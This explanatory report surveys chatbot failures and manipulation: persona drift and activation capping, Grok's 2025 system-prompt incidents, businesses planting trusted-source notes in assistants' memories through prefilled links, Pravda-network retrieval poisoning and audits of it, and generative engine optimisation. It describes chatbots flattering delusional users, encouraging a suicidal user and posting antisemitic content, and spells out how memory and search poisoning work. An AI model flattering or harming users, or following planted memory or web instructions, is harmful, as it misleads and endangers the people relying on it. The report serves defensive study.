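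Distance from the Assistant also predicts harm imperfectly. It correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, which means it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Very few harmful answers came from models near the Assistant end.

In some of the conversations, the models gave harmful replies. A simulated user told Qwen that relatives were worried about the user's beliefs about AI consciousness, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Qwen promised to be the sole companion of a user who was withdrawing from other people. Llama encouraged a user who hinted at suicide. None of these users had tried to make the model misbehave. These conversations resemble the allegations in the lawsuits against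 OpenAI, but they were simulated and involved different models, so they can't show what happened in those cases.

### Keeping the model within its usual range

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such answers with activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. If **v** is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, then

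**h**′ = **h** − min(**v** · **h** − τ, 0) **v**

Suppose τ is 4. An answer at position 6 stays as it is, because min(6 − 4, 0) is 0. For an answer at position 1, min(1 − 4, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3**v** and brings the position up to 4. Ordinary steering would have pushed both answers by the same amount, even though the first needed no correction.

The researchers set τ near the Assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that asked for harmful answers in character, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The researchers chose these settings after comparing many on the same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well the cap works.

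Lu and colleagues also replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages but with the cap in place. Qwen no longer endorsed the delusions and instead suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress. The researchers don't claim these were the best possible answers.

The experiments did not include frontier models or models that reason at length before answering, and nobody has yet repeated the drift measurements with real users. Capping also preserves whatever character the developer has given the Assistant. If training has made that character flatter users, as OpenAI's training did in April 2025, a model could stay well within its usual range and still tell the candle-maker to quit her job.

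## Instructions in the prompt: Grok in 2025 and planted assistant memories

Few people can access the numbers inside a commercial model, but a chatbot's operator can change its behavior by editing a paragraph of instructions. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed such instructions for offensive posts by its chatbot, Grok. By early 2026, other businesses were trying to slip text into the notes that assistants keep about their users.

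### How a few lines change a chatbot

A system prompt does not change a model's weights, and it affects the model's answers only while it is in place. If the persona selection model is right, the prompt works as evidence about which character is speaking.

The essay *Alignment fine-tuning is character writing* gives a small example. Its author wrote a 300-word description of a fictional woman, mentioning that she was half French, and told a model to answer as she would. In its first reply, the model began talking about wine and cheese for no apparent reason. The description left most of her character unspecified, and the model used a stereotype to supply the rest.

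This can also be useful. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that models often write better code when users ask for it in the style of the well-known programmer John Carmack, because Carmack appears often enough in training data for a model to imitate him. In both cases, a few words in the prompt bring out a lot of behavior that its writer didn't specify, some of which may be unwelcome.

### May 2025: South Africa in every answer

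Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns, and replies in public when users tag it. On 14 May 2025 it began to raise "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated topics. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* notes that a South African court and experts have rejected the claim of a genocide. When a user asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, Grok replied with reports of farm murders and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. When another user asked how often the television company HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the same subject.

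The replies stopped within a few hours. More than a day later, xAI announced that someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes and made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on the day of the replies. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out that xAI didn't name the person or give details of the change.

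The explanation fits the appearance of these replies under unrelated questions, because a line about South Africa in the system prompt is part of the model's input even when the question is about baseball. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't tell whether the line required these replies or the model applied it too widely. In a reply to a user reported by SpaceDaily, Grok wrote that xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots' accounts of their own workings are unreliable, but an instruction in the prompt is text the model can read, so this reply deserves a little more weight than most such accounts.

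### July 2025: sixteen hours

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt that weekend telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI also added an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On 8 July Grok's account praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a 1992 video game.

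When xAI apologised on 12 July, it blamed a different set of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's account, and a personal website, *Groks instructies*, reproduces the full thread. A software update had added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt on X at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm, just over 16 hours after the update. They then deleted the instructions, tested the fix by replaying the threads that had set off the posts, and brought the bot back on the day of the apology.

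xAI tested the instructions separately and named three as the cause. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, and each might suit a bot that chats about sport. The examples in this table are invented.

| Instruction, shortened | In a thread about football | In a thread of antisemitic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | A frank opinion of the referee | An insult presented as honesty |
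| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | Friendly banter | Antisemitic banter |
| Reply like a human, be engaging and don't repeat what the post already contains | A new joke | A new accusation |

The second instruction is to match the tone of any post, so in a hateful thread Grok should sound hateful. The third makes this worse because it rules out repeating the post, so Grok can't merely agree and has to add something. Its reply then becomes part of the thread, and if the next user responds more harshly, Grok has a more extreme tone to match. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

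Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Training on user approval had made GPT-4o too agreeable a few months earlier, but a few lines in Grok's prompt apparently had a similar effect without any retraining. Grok may have recognised accurately what an extremist wanted to hear, and the instructions gave it a reason to say it. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that it misread these users.

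The sharpest official response came from Turkey. According to eWeek, authorities there opened a criminal investigation into posts that allegedly insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk, and a court ordered restrictions on access to Grok's content. In *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) recalls telling the Associated Press that people buying software "don't want surprises" of this kind. Musk nevertheless announced that Tesla cars would soon include Grok, KnowTechie reports.

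### Was it the prompt or the training?

xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and some evidence supports this. Reports collected in *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, suggest that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler. If the two versions ran on the same weights, a change in training alone would probably have affected both.

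But the update doesn't seem to explain everything. Soon after 4 July, and apparently before the worst posts, Grok agreed with a user that a particular group in Hollywood was inserting subversive themes into films, and named Jewish executives. In the exchange thezvi reproduces, users had led Grok to this answer one question at a time, much as in the threads xAI later described. If the exchange happened before the evening of 7 July, the obsolete instructions can't have caused it, and the public line about political incorrectness becomes a more likely influence.

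The historian Angus Johnston also cited posts in which Grok introduced hateful content without provocation. An instruction to mirror users can't easily explain those posts. But screenshots are uncertain evidence that Grok was unprovoked because, as thezvi warns, posts addressed to Grok can contain invisible text.

Several observers doubted that any prompt could change a chatbot so much. Solomon Messing of New York University, interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, thought a change in training more likely. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports speculation that xAI had trained Grok on replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts", and thezvi raised the possibility of emergent misalignment. xAI's first statement, on 8 July, had also mentioned updating the model where training could be improved. However, Messing and thezvi commented before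 xAI published the obsolete instructions, so they were judging the milder line that was already public, which asked for politically incorrect claims only if they were "well substantiated". Their doubts are therefore a weaker objection to xAI's later explanation, which included an explicit order to match the user's tone.

The two causes could also have worked together. To separate them, a developer would run the same threads through the model from before any suspect training and the model from after it, each with and without the added instructions. Suppose the share of hateful replies came out like this:

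| | Without the added instructions | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | 0.1% | 1% |
| Later weights | 0.2% | 12% |

With these invented figures, neither change alone raises the rate much. A company that removed the instructions but kept the later weights would see the rate fall from 12% to 0.2% and blame the prompt. If it instead restored the earlier weights and kept the instructions, it would see the rate fall to 1% and blame the training. xAI described tests of the first kind, which are good evidence that the instructions contributed but don't show that a differently trained model would have responded the same way. An outsider could check part of this by giving the published instructions and the original threads to other companies' models.

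The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a related test of Grok's politics. New York Times reporters put 41 survey questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt, which called for politically incorrect answers.

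By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers. If the underlying model stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that prompts alone can shift a chatbot's politics. The shifts to the left also suggest that prompt writers have only loose control over the result. The reporters didn't test the antisemitic posts.

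Deleting the instructions didn't fully solve the problem. Grok 4, a new model that xAI released that week, has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. On 15 July, xAI said it had changed the prompt again to prevent both (quoted in Willison, 2025). The offensive answer about its surname came from retrieved pages, so the problem could recur with the old instructions gone and the weights unchanged.

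### Companies that plant memories

Many assistants store notes about each user, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and use them in later conversations. A stored note works much like a system prompt for one person, so an outsider who can add a note can influence how the assistant responds to that person without access to the company that runs it.

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were trying to do this to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipes. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in to provide a summary and remember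 the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools made the buttons easy to add to a website.

If this works, the assistant treats the note as the user's own preference and responds as if she trusts a company that she may know only from one article. When she later asks which invoicing software other freelancers recommend, it may put that company first, and she may assume that the product is popular. Most of the examples Microsoft printed were instructions to treat the company as an authority or cite it in future. In the most aggressive, the company tried to store whole passages of advertising copy, including product features.

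Microsoft's report illustrates the danger with hypothetical cases in which a finance director signs a contract worth millions, a business owner puts the firm's reserves into cryptocurrency, and a parent isn't told about a game's unmoderated chat. Microsoft used a fictional website to demonstrate that a link could add a memory, but in real traffic it counted only attempts, not successes. It didn't measure whether users' recommendations changed, and it identified no user who was harmed. The prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, and several earlier examples no longer worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

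The count is also hard to generalise from. It covers links in emails, so it misses buttons that people found only on websites, and it gives little indication of how many users clicked. Microsoft has some commercial interest in the threat because it sells the security tools it recommends for finding such links, though the purpose of the prompts it printed is clear enough.

Some of the prompts promoted health and financial sites, where bad advice can do more damage than a poor choice of software. Microsoft adds that a trusted site may include comments from strangers. An assistant that has stored the site as an authority may give those comments more weight too, even though the company that planted the note never intended this.

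### Published prompts and change controls

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders look for changes, which clearly helped in one case. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could see the prompt and pointed out the line, and the company removed it. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had made the change without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025).

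After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, but this didn't prevent the July posts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending politically correct people never appeared in the history of the published prompts. This fits xAI's account that a software update brought back old instructions, but it also means the public had no chance to spot them. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommends publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

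Other companies disclose less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier models. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps and logged changes, but it left out some tool descriptions, and its commitment didn't cover businesses that build on its models. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the researcher Renée DiResta wants companies to publish every version of their prompts and to disclose post-training adjustments to a model's behaviour, which a public prompt doesn't reveal.

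Change controls are meant to catch a bad instruction before it reaches users. In May xAI promised that employees could no longer edit the prompt without review and that a team would monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, a software update added instructions without anyone editing the public prompt, so a review limited to prompt edits could easily have missed them. A test of the complete text that reaches the model would have been more likely to catch them. xAI said it already tested Grok's prompt and tools together before releases, but those tests evidently either didn't cover this update or didn't catch its effect. Monitoring detected the posts, but hours passed before staff switched the bot off.

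Nobody outside xAI can say how well the stricter tests it introduced in July 2025 have worked. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records that in March 2026 X was investigating Grok again, this time over racist posts the chatbot had written in response to users' prompts. The tests may have stopped other failures, but they hadn't solved the problem.

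### Detecting a changed prompt from outside

An auditor can sometimes detect a change without seeing the prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that other researchers had designed to find out whether two services use the same prompt. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the chatbot a fixed set of open questions several times each, and repeat this at a later date.
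2. Turn every answer into an embedding, average the embeddings for each date, and compute the similarity of the two averages.
3. For each question, shuffle the answers from both dates into two random groups, and compute the similarity again. Do this many times.
4. Count how often the random groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, report a change.

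If the prompt hasn't changed, the dates are interchangeable, and shuffling them should make little difference. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce averages as far apart as the real ones, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

In one experiment, the researchers gave models a short neutral prompt and then the same prompt with a religious identity added. The test caught 73 of 77 such changes in GPT-4o and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm in 23 unchanged pairs for each model. It did about as well when the prompt made the model believe a conspiracy theory and told it not to say so, even though none of the questions mentioned the theory. When the starting point was Grok 4's published prompt, the test caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged pairs.

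The researchers made these changes themselves, between two sets of answers collected one after the other. Regular monitoring is harder. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who ran one independent test a week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Kröger and Barkett note that long-term use would need a correction for repeated tests. The test also doesn't show whether a change came from a new prompt or new training, or whether it was harmful or an improvement, so someone still has to read the answers. And it needs a sample from before the change, so it is of little use for detecting a slant that was there from the start.

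### Memory that users can inspect

To deal with planted memories, Microsoft recommends that users check the notes their assistant has stored and delete any they don't recognise. Copilot lets users see these notes and switch its memory off altogether. Users can therefore remove a planted instruction themselves, which they can't do with a system prompt. But they have to suspect a problem first, and a note that describes a health website as a good source may look like something they once asked for.

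Microsoft also blocks known patterns of hostile instructions and tries to separate a user's requests from text from elsewhere. That separation works better against instructions hidden in a web page or document than against these buttons, which put a company's words in the box where the user normally types. An assistant could ask for confirmation before it saved a new trusted source, but this would interrupt people who did want it to remember one. Microsoft reports that some of the earlier attacks have stopped working, but does not say how many planted notes its filters block or how many users find and delete the rest.

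## The Pravda network and chatbots that search the web

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Someone who publishes web pages for them to find only needs a user to ask the right question, whereas a company that plants a note in someone's assistant needs that person to click a link. The best-known test of what such a publisher can achieve is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Since 2025, several teams have measured how often chatbots repeat claims from this network and similar sites. Their results range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things.

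### Millions of articles and few readers

Pravda, which means "truth" in Russian, is also called Portal Kombat. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, first identified five sites, all aimed at European countries. By June 2024 there were 59, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later counted about 182 across 74 countries. According to Meduza (2025), the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. It mostly translates material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram, and writes almost none of the articles itself.

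The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found the sites so awkward to use that it doubted they were meant for people. It inferred that their main purpose was to feed text to automated systems. It called this practice LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of false or slanted text online so that chatbots will repeat it.

The inference is plausible but not strong, since people who mass-produce websites may not care how the sites look. Better evidence of intent comes from John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who makes propaganda in Moscow. According to UTS, he said his own websites were designed to "train AI models" and claimed they had infected about 35% of the world's AI. He may well be sincere about the purpose, but the percentage deserves less trust. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often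 exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Training or search?

The network's text could reach a chatbot through training or web searches. A company can block a website from its chatbot's searches, but it may have to retrain the model to remove what the model has already learned.

Pravda's articles could reach AI models through their training data, though nobody has shown that they have. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny fraction of an archive that saves roughly two billion pages a month, but it could be a large share of a model's training data about a minor event in Ukraine.

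To test for memorisation, DFRLab used the same kind of completion test as Waight and colleagues, with an article's opening sentence as the prompt. The method needs a large base model, and the one DFRLab used, Llama 3.1 405B, has training text that ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. So the researchers tried older propaganda:

- The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023.
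- It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites whose articles Common Crawl had saved as empty pages, for the same reason that it misses most automated advertisements. Press releases on the same sites load normally, and the model could recite one of those.

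A page in the archive may therefore never reach a model. DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised." This is true of the RT article, but DFRLab's evidence about Pravda doesn't establish it. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, which concerned backdoors, not opinions about a war.

The evidence for retrieval is more direct, because chatbots have linked to Pravda pages in their answers. The timing also suggests retrieval, since chatbots can't have learned much from the 37 English Pravda articles that Common Crawl held four months before the first big audit came out in March 2025. This isn't conclusive, because companies also run their own crawlers and a model could have learned the same claims from RT. But the problem researchers have observed so far seems to come mainly from search.

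### Four audits

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, carried out that first audit. It put 15 false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, as Axios first reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources, according to The Daily Declaration (2025).

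Alyukov and colleagues checked this in April 2025 with 13 questions. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site.

The British think tank Demos looked at a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It poses as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine put 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles to five models in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, when asked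 about this claim, cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence. Of the roughly 3,000 answers in the test, 16.6% served the operation's purposes, either by endorsing a claim or by treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

The highest figures come from the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately tested claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

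| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by Pravda, some in leading form | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions, 10 of them on obscure claims | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 lurid claims from one sanctioned foundation | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

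### Why the figures differ

NewsGuard's questions included "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, according to Nukta. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, yes or no. A chatbot can get NewsGuard's question wrong just by going along with the user, so NewsGuard's figure probably includes some ordinary sycophancy. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* says NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to be counted as repeating it, and that NewsGuard declined to release its full list. Leading questions are still realistic, because someone who already believes a rumour will tend to ask why it happened.

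The audits also counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim, and they accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that mentioned a claim in order to flag it as disinformation. The Global Disinformation Index counted every repetition, then sorted the results. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Multiplying these by the overall rates gives a figure closer to the one Alyukov and colleagues used:

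Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20% of all answers
Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34% of all answers

On a stricter count, the 70% falls to between a fifth and a third. That is still several times 5%, but the choice of topics probably explains much of the remaining difference.

The results varied widely between chatbots. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 28 came from Copilot, which cited the network in 27% of its answers. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it, yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Most of the false answers in this audit therefore had no visible connection with Pravda, and only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or hallucinated its support for them. Alyukov and colleagues couldn't rule out hallucination, though they thought it unlikely because several chatbots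 failed on the same questions.

It also matters whether an audit tests the product that people use. Alyukov and colleagues typed their questions into the chatbots' ordinary websites, with search available. Demos tested some models that companies sell to software developers. OpenAI replied that one of these, GPT-4.1 Mini, had never been part of the public ChatGPT and had since been retired, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. These are fair points about ChatGPT's users, but other businesses build chatbots on such models, and their customers can't easily find out which model they are using.

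Finally, a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers stated this as fact, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry without comment, some added a warning, and some said there was no evidence for it. An audit based on a single try could have recorded any of these answers.

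### Gaps in the news

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. A data void is a topic on which little reliable material exists, so a search returns mostly unreliable pages. On this account, a chatbot cites Pravda because it can find nothing better. If grooming worked, they reason, links to Pravda should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But none of the 96 answers to their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained one. All 34 came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

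This would be a good test of grooming through training, which might shift a model's answers on many subjects, but it is a poor test of grooming through search. Search engines rank pages against each other, so a propaganda site will seldom come first on a subject that major news organisations cover, but it can easily do so when no other site covers the subject. A successful campaign would therefore produce the same pattern as an innocent gap in coverage.

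Alyukov and colleagues anticipate something like this. They say a campaign designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. That is evidence against careful targeting, but a network that copies everything will also fill the voids, with almost no extra effort.

A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event. Mainstream news organisations hadn't reported the capture of Volnoye because, according to the Global Disinformation Index, it hadn't happened. Journalists don't usually report non-events, so a new falsehood has no competing coverage until someone debunks it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially, and they don't excuse developers. They mostly locate the problem in what the models do when only one side has published anything, rather than in what Russia has done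 to the models.

It is more persuasive about the size of the problem. A user sees a false claim only if the question is specific, the topic is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions about the war concern a data void. At the rates above, Claude would present a false claim as true in about 20 answers and Mistral in about 34, or 0.2% to 0.34% of all answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such questions people ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish aggregate data on users' questions.

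People who do ask about Volnoye probably have a reason, such as having relatives there or wanting to check the claim after seeing it on Telegram. Mistral's plain "yes" would give a worried relative the Russian defence ministry's version as fact.

### Half a million answers a month

In June 2026 the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* put a number on this exposure. It estimated that people in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. The calculation has four steps:

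1. Take the percentage of people in each country who use chatbots for news, from a 2025 Reuters survey, and multiply it by the population. This gives the number of news-related visits a month.
2. Multiply by Ukraine's share of interest in the news, estimated from Google Trends, which scores search topics relative to the most popular one. If one topic scores 100 and another 50, and there are no others, the second has 50/150, or a third, of the searches.
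3. Multiply by the average number of questions people ask per visit, to turn visits into answers.
4. Multiply by 18%, the share of answers that another think tank, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found to be influenced by Russian sources.

The first three steps produce about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month (the total divided by 0.18). That number is plausible for the whole EU, but it may be too low. Step 1 assumes that each person who uses a chatbot for news does so once a month, and many do so more often, as the American Sunlight Project points out. Step 2 could make the estimate too high, because a short list of rival topics would exaggerate Ukraine's share.

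The weakest assumption is in step 4. The 18% is the share of answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). An answer that quotes a Russian news agency and then contradicts it would count, so the figure doesn't measure how many people read something false. Some of the 300 questions were also deliberately biased or malicious (Desmarais, 2025, *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*). Applying the result to everything Europeans ask about Ukraine assumes that their questions resemble those in the study.

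The first row below is the published estimate, and the other rows use invented figures to show how much depends on these two assumptions.

| News visits per user per month | Share of answers citing Russian state sources | Answers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 504,000 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50,400 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.04 million |
| 10 | 1.8% | 504,000 |

The American Sunlight Project calls its result a conservative baseline, but the estimate could be much too high or much too low, so the words "at least" aren't justified. The estimate also covers Russian state sources in general, so it can't measure how many of these answers the Pravda network influenced.

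### A fitness tracker that doesn't exist

Companies also have reason to use this technique. Generative engine optimisation means shaping web pages so that chatbots find, cite and recommend them. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 firms that offer it. Much of their work is ordinary marketing, but The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes how chatbots came to recommend the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that doesn't exist. An imaginary product makes an ideal data void, because no customers have reviewed it and no rivals have criticised it.

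One person can do this with a single page. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* recounts how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain used a blog post to get chatbots to describe him as a champion hot-dog eater among journalists. The article also cites a December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, in which about 67% of the sources ChatGPT used for recommendations were blogs and online lists, a third of them on sites with little standing. Nearly 80% of the blog posts had been updated that year. A seller who revises a flattering list every few months may therefore do better than an independent reviewer whose careful comparison is two years old, and a shopper who asked for the best tracker would have no way to tell.

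At least one government other than Russia's also seems to have tried to influence chatbots. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, August 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government had set up. The institute published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

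Intent is hard to prove from the pages alone. Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's pages that Demos examined gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, which he treats as a sign that the operation configured them for machines. The flyingpenguin post objects that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting by default, and that it also appears on Demos's own page about the report. The post is a polemic, but anyone can check the claim about Demos's page by viewing its source, and the setting is weak evidence of motive when so many innocent sites share it.

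### Blocking sites and labelling sources

The simplest defence against bad search results is an exclusion list of sites that a chatbot's search must ignore. The Global Disinformation Index tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of 34 answers without the list, and behind only one with it. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often either way, 10 times out of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

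Copying between sites is a likely reason. Miller and colleagues found that the models reached the foundation's material through 437 links, across sites that repeat one another and so make one source look like many. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also reports links to Pravda in Wikipedia articles, which no developer would block, and in the notes that X users add to correct misleading posts. In the Global Disinformation Index's tests, Mistral presented false claims as true more often than Claude did, even though Mistral, unlike Claude, never appeared to read RT, Sputnik or the news agency TASS. Blocking the famous outlets may also remove a useful clue, since many readers know how to judge a claim from Sputnik but not the same claim from an unfamiliar site.

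Source labels are meant to preserve that clue. When Claude answered the question about Volnoye, it named the Russian defence ministry and state media as its only sources and said it had found no independent confirmation, so a reader could judge the claim sensibly. Across the test, Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, compared with 20% for Mistral. However, one of the two ways Claude searched produced no citations, so software that adds labels to links would miss some sources. Labels can also be too mild. In 30 answers that Alyukov and colleagues studied, a chatbot cited Pravda without using it to support a falsehood. Only one of these answers explicitly called the site a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

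Alyukov and colleagues want search engines to detect data voids and pass a warning to the chatbots that rely on them. They also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance. That could help with long-running stories such as the supposed laboratories, but not with newly invented events, because nobody can write about those in advance.

Another approach is to make the model depend less on search results. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, 2026) reports that misleading pages badly damaged the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems on four sets of questions, and that a new method restored it even when every retrieved page was misleading. The correct facts must then presumably come from the model's training, which can't include last week's fighting. For recent events, one of Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye is close to the best a chatbot can do. It said that the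 available sources contained no evidence of a Russian takeover and that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting, hadn't listed the village among recent captures. A developer could train a model to answer this way whenever all the reports come from one interested party, but the model would then also be slow to confirm true reports from places where only one side has anyone on the ground.

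## Using a model's knowledge of people to persuade them

Even without planted pages or memories, an operator can instruct a chatbot to use its knowledge of people to change users' minds. In recent experiments, chatbots have done this more effectively than expert human persuaders, mainly by making many claims, some of them false. In the largest study, information about the individual user made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Most of the persuasive effect fades within months.

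### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets people weigh them. Manipulation is the harmful kind, which bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

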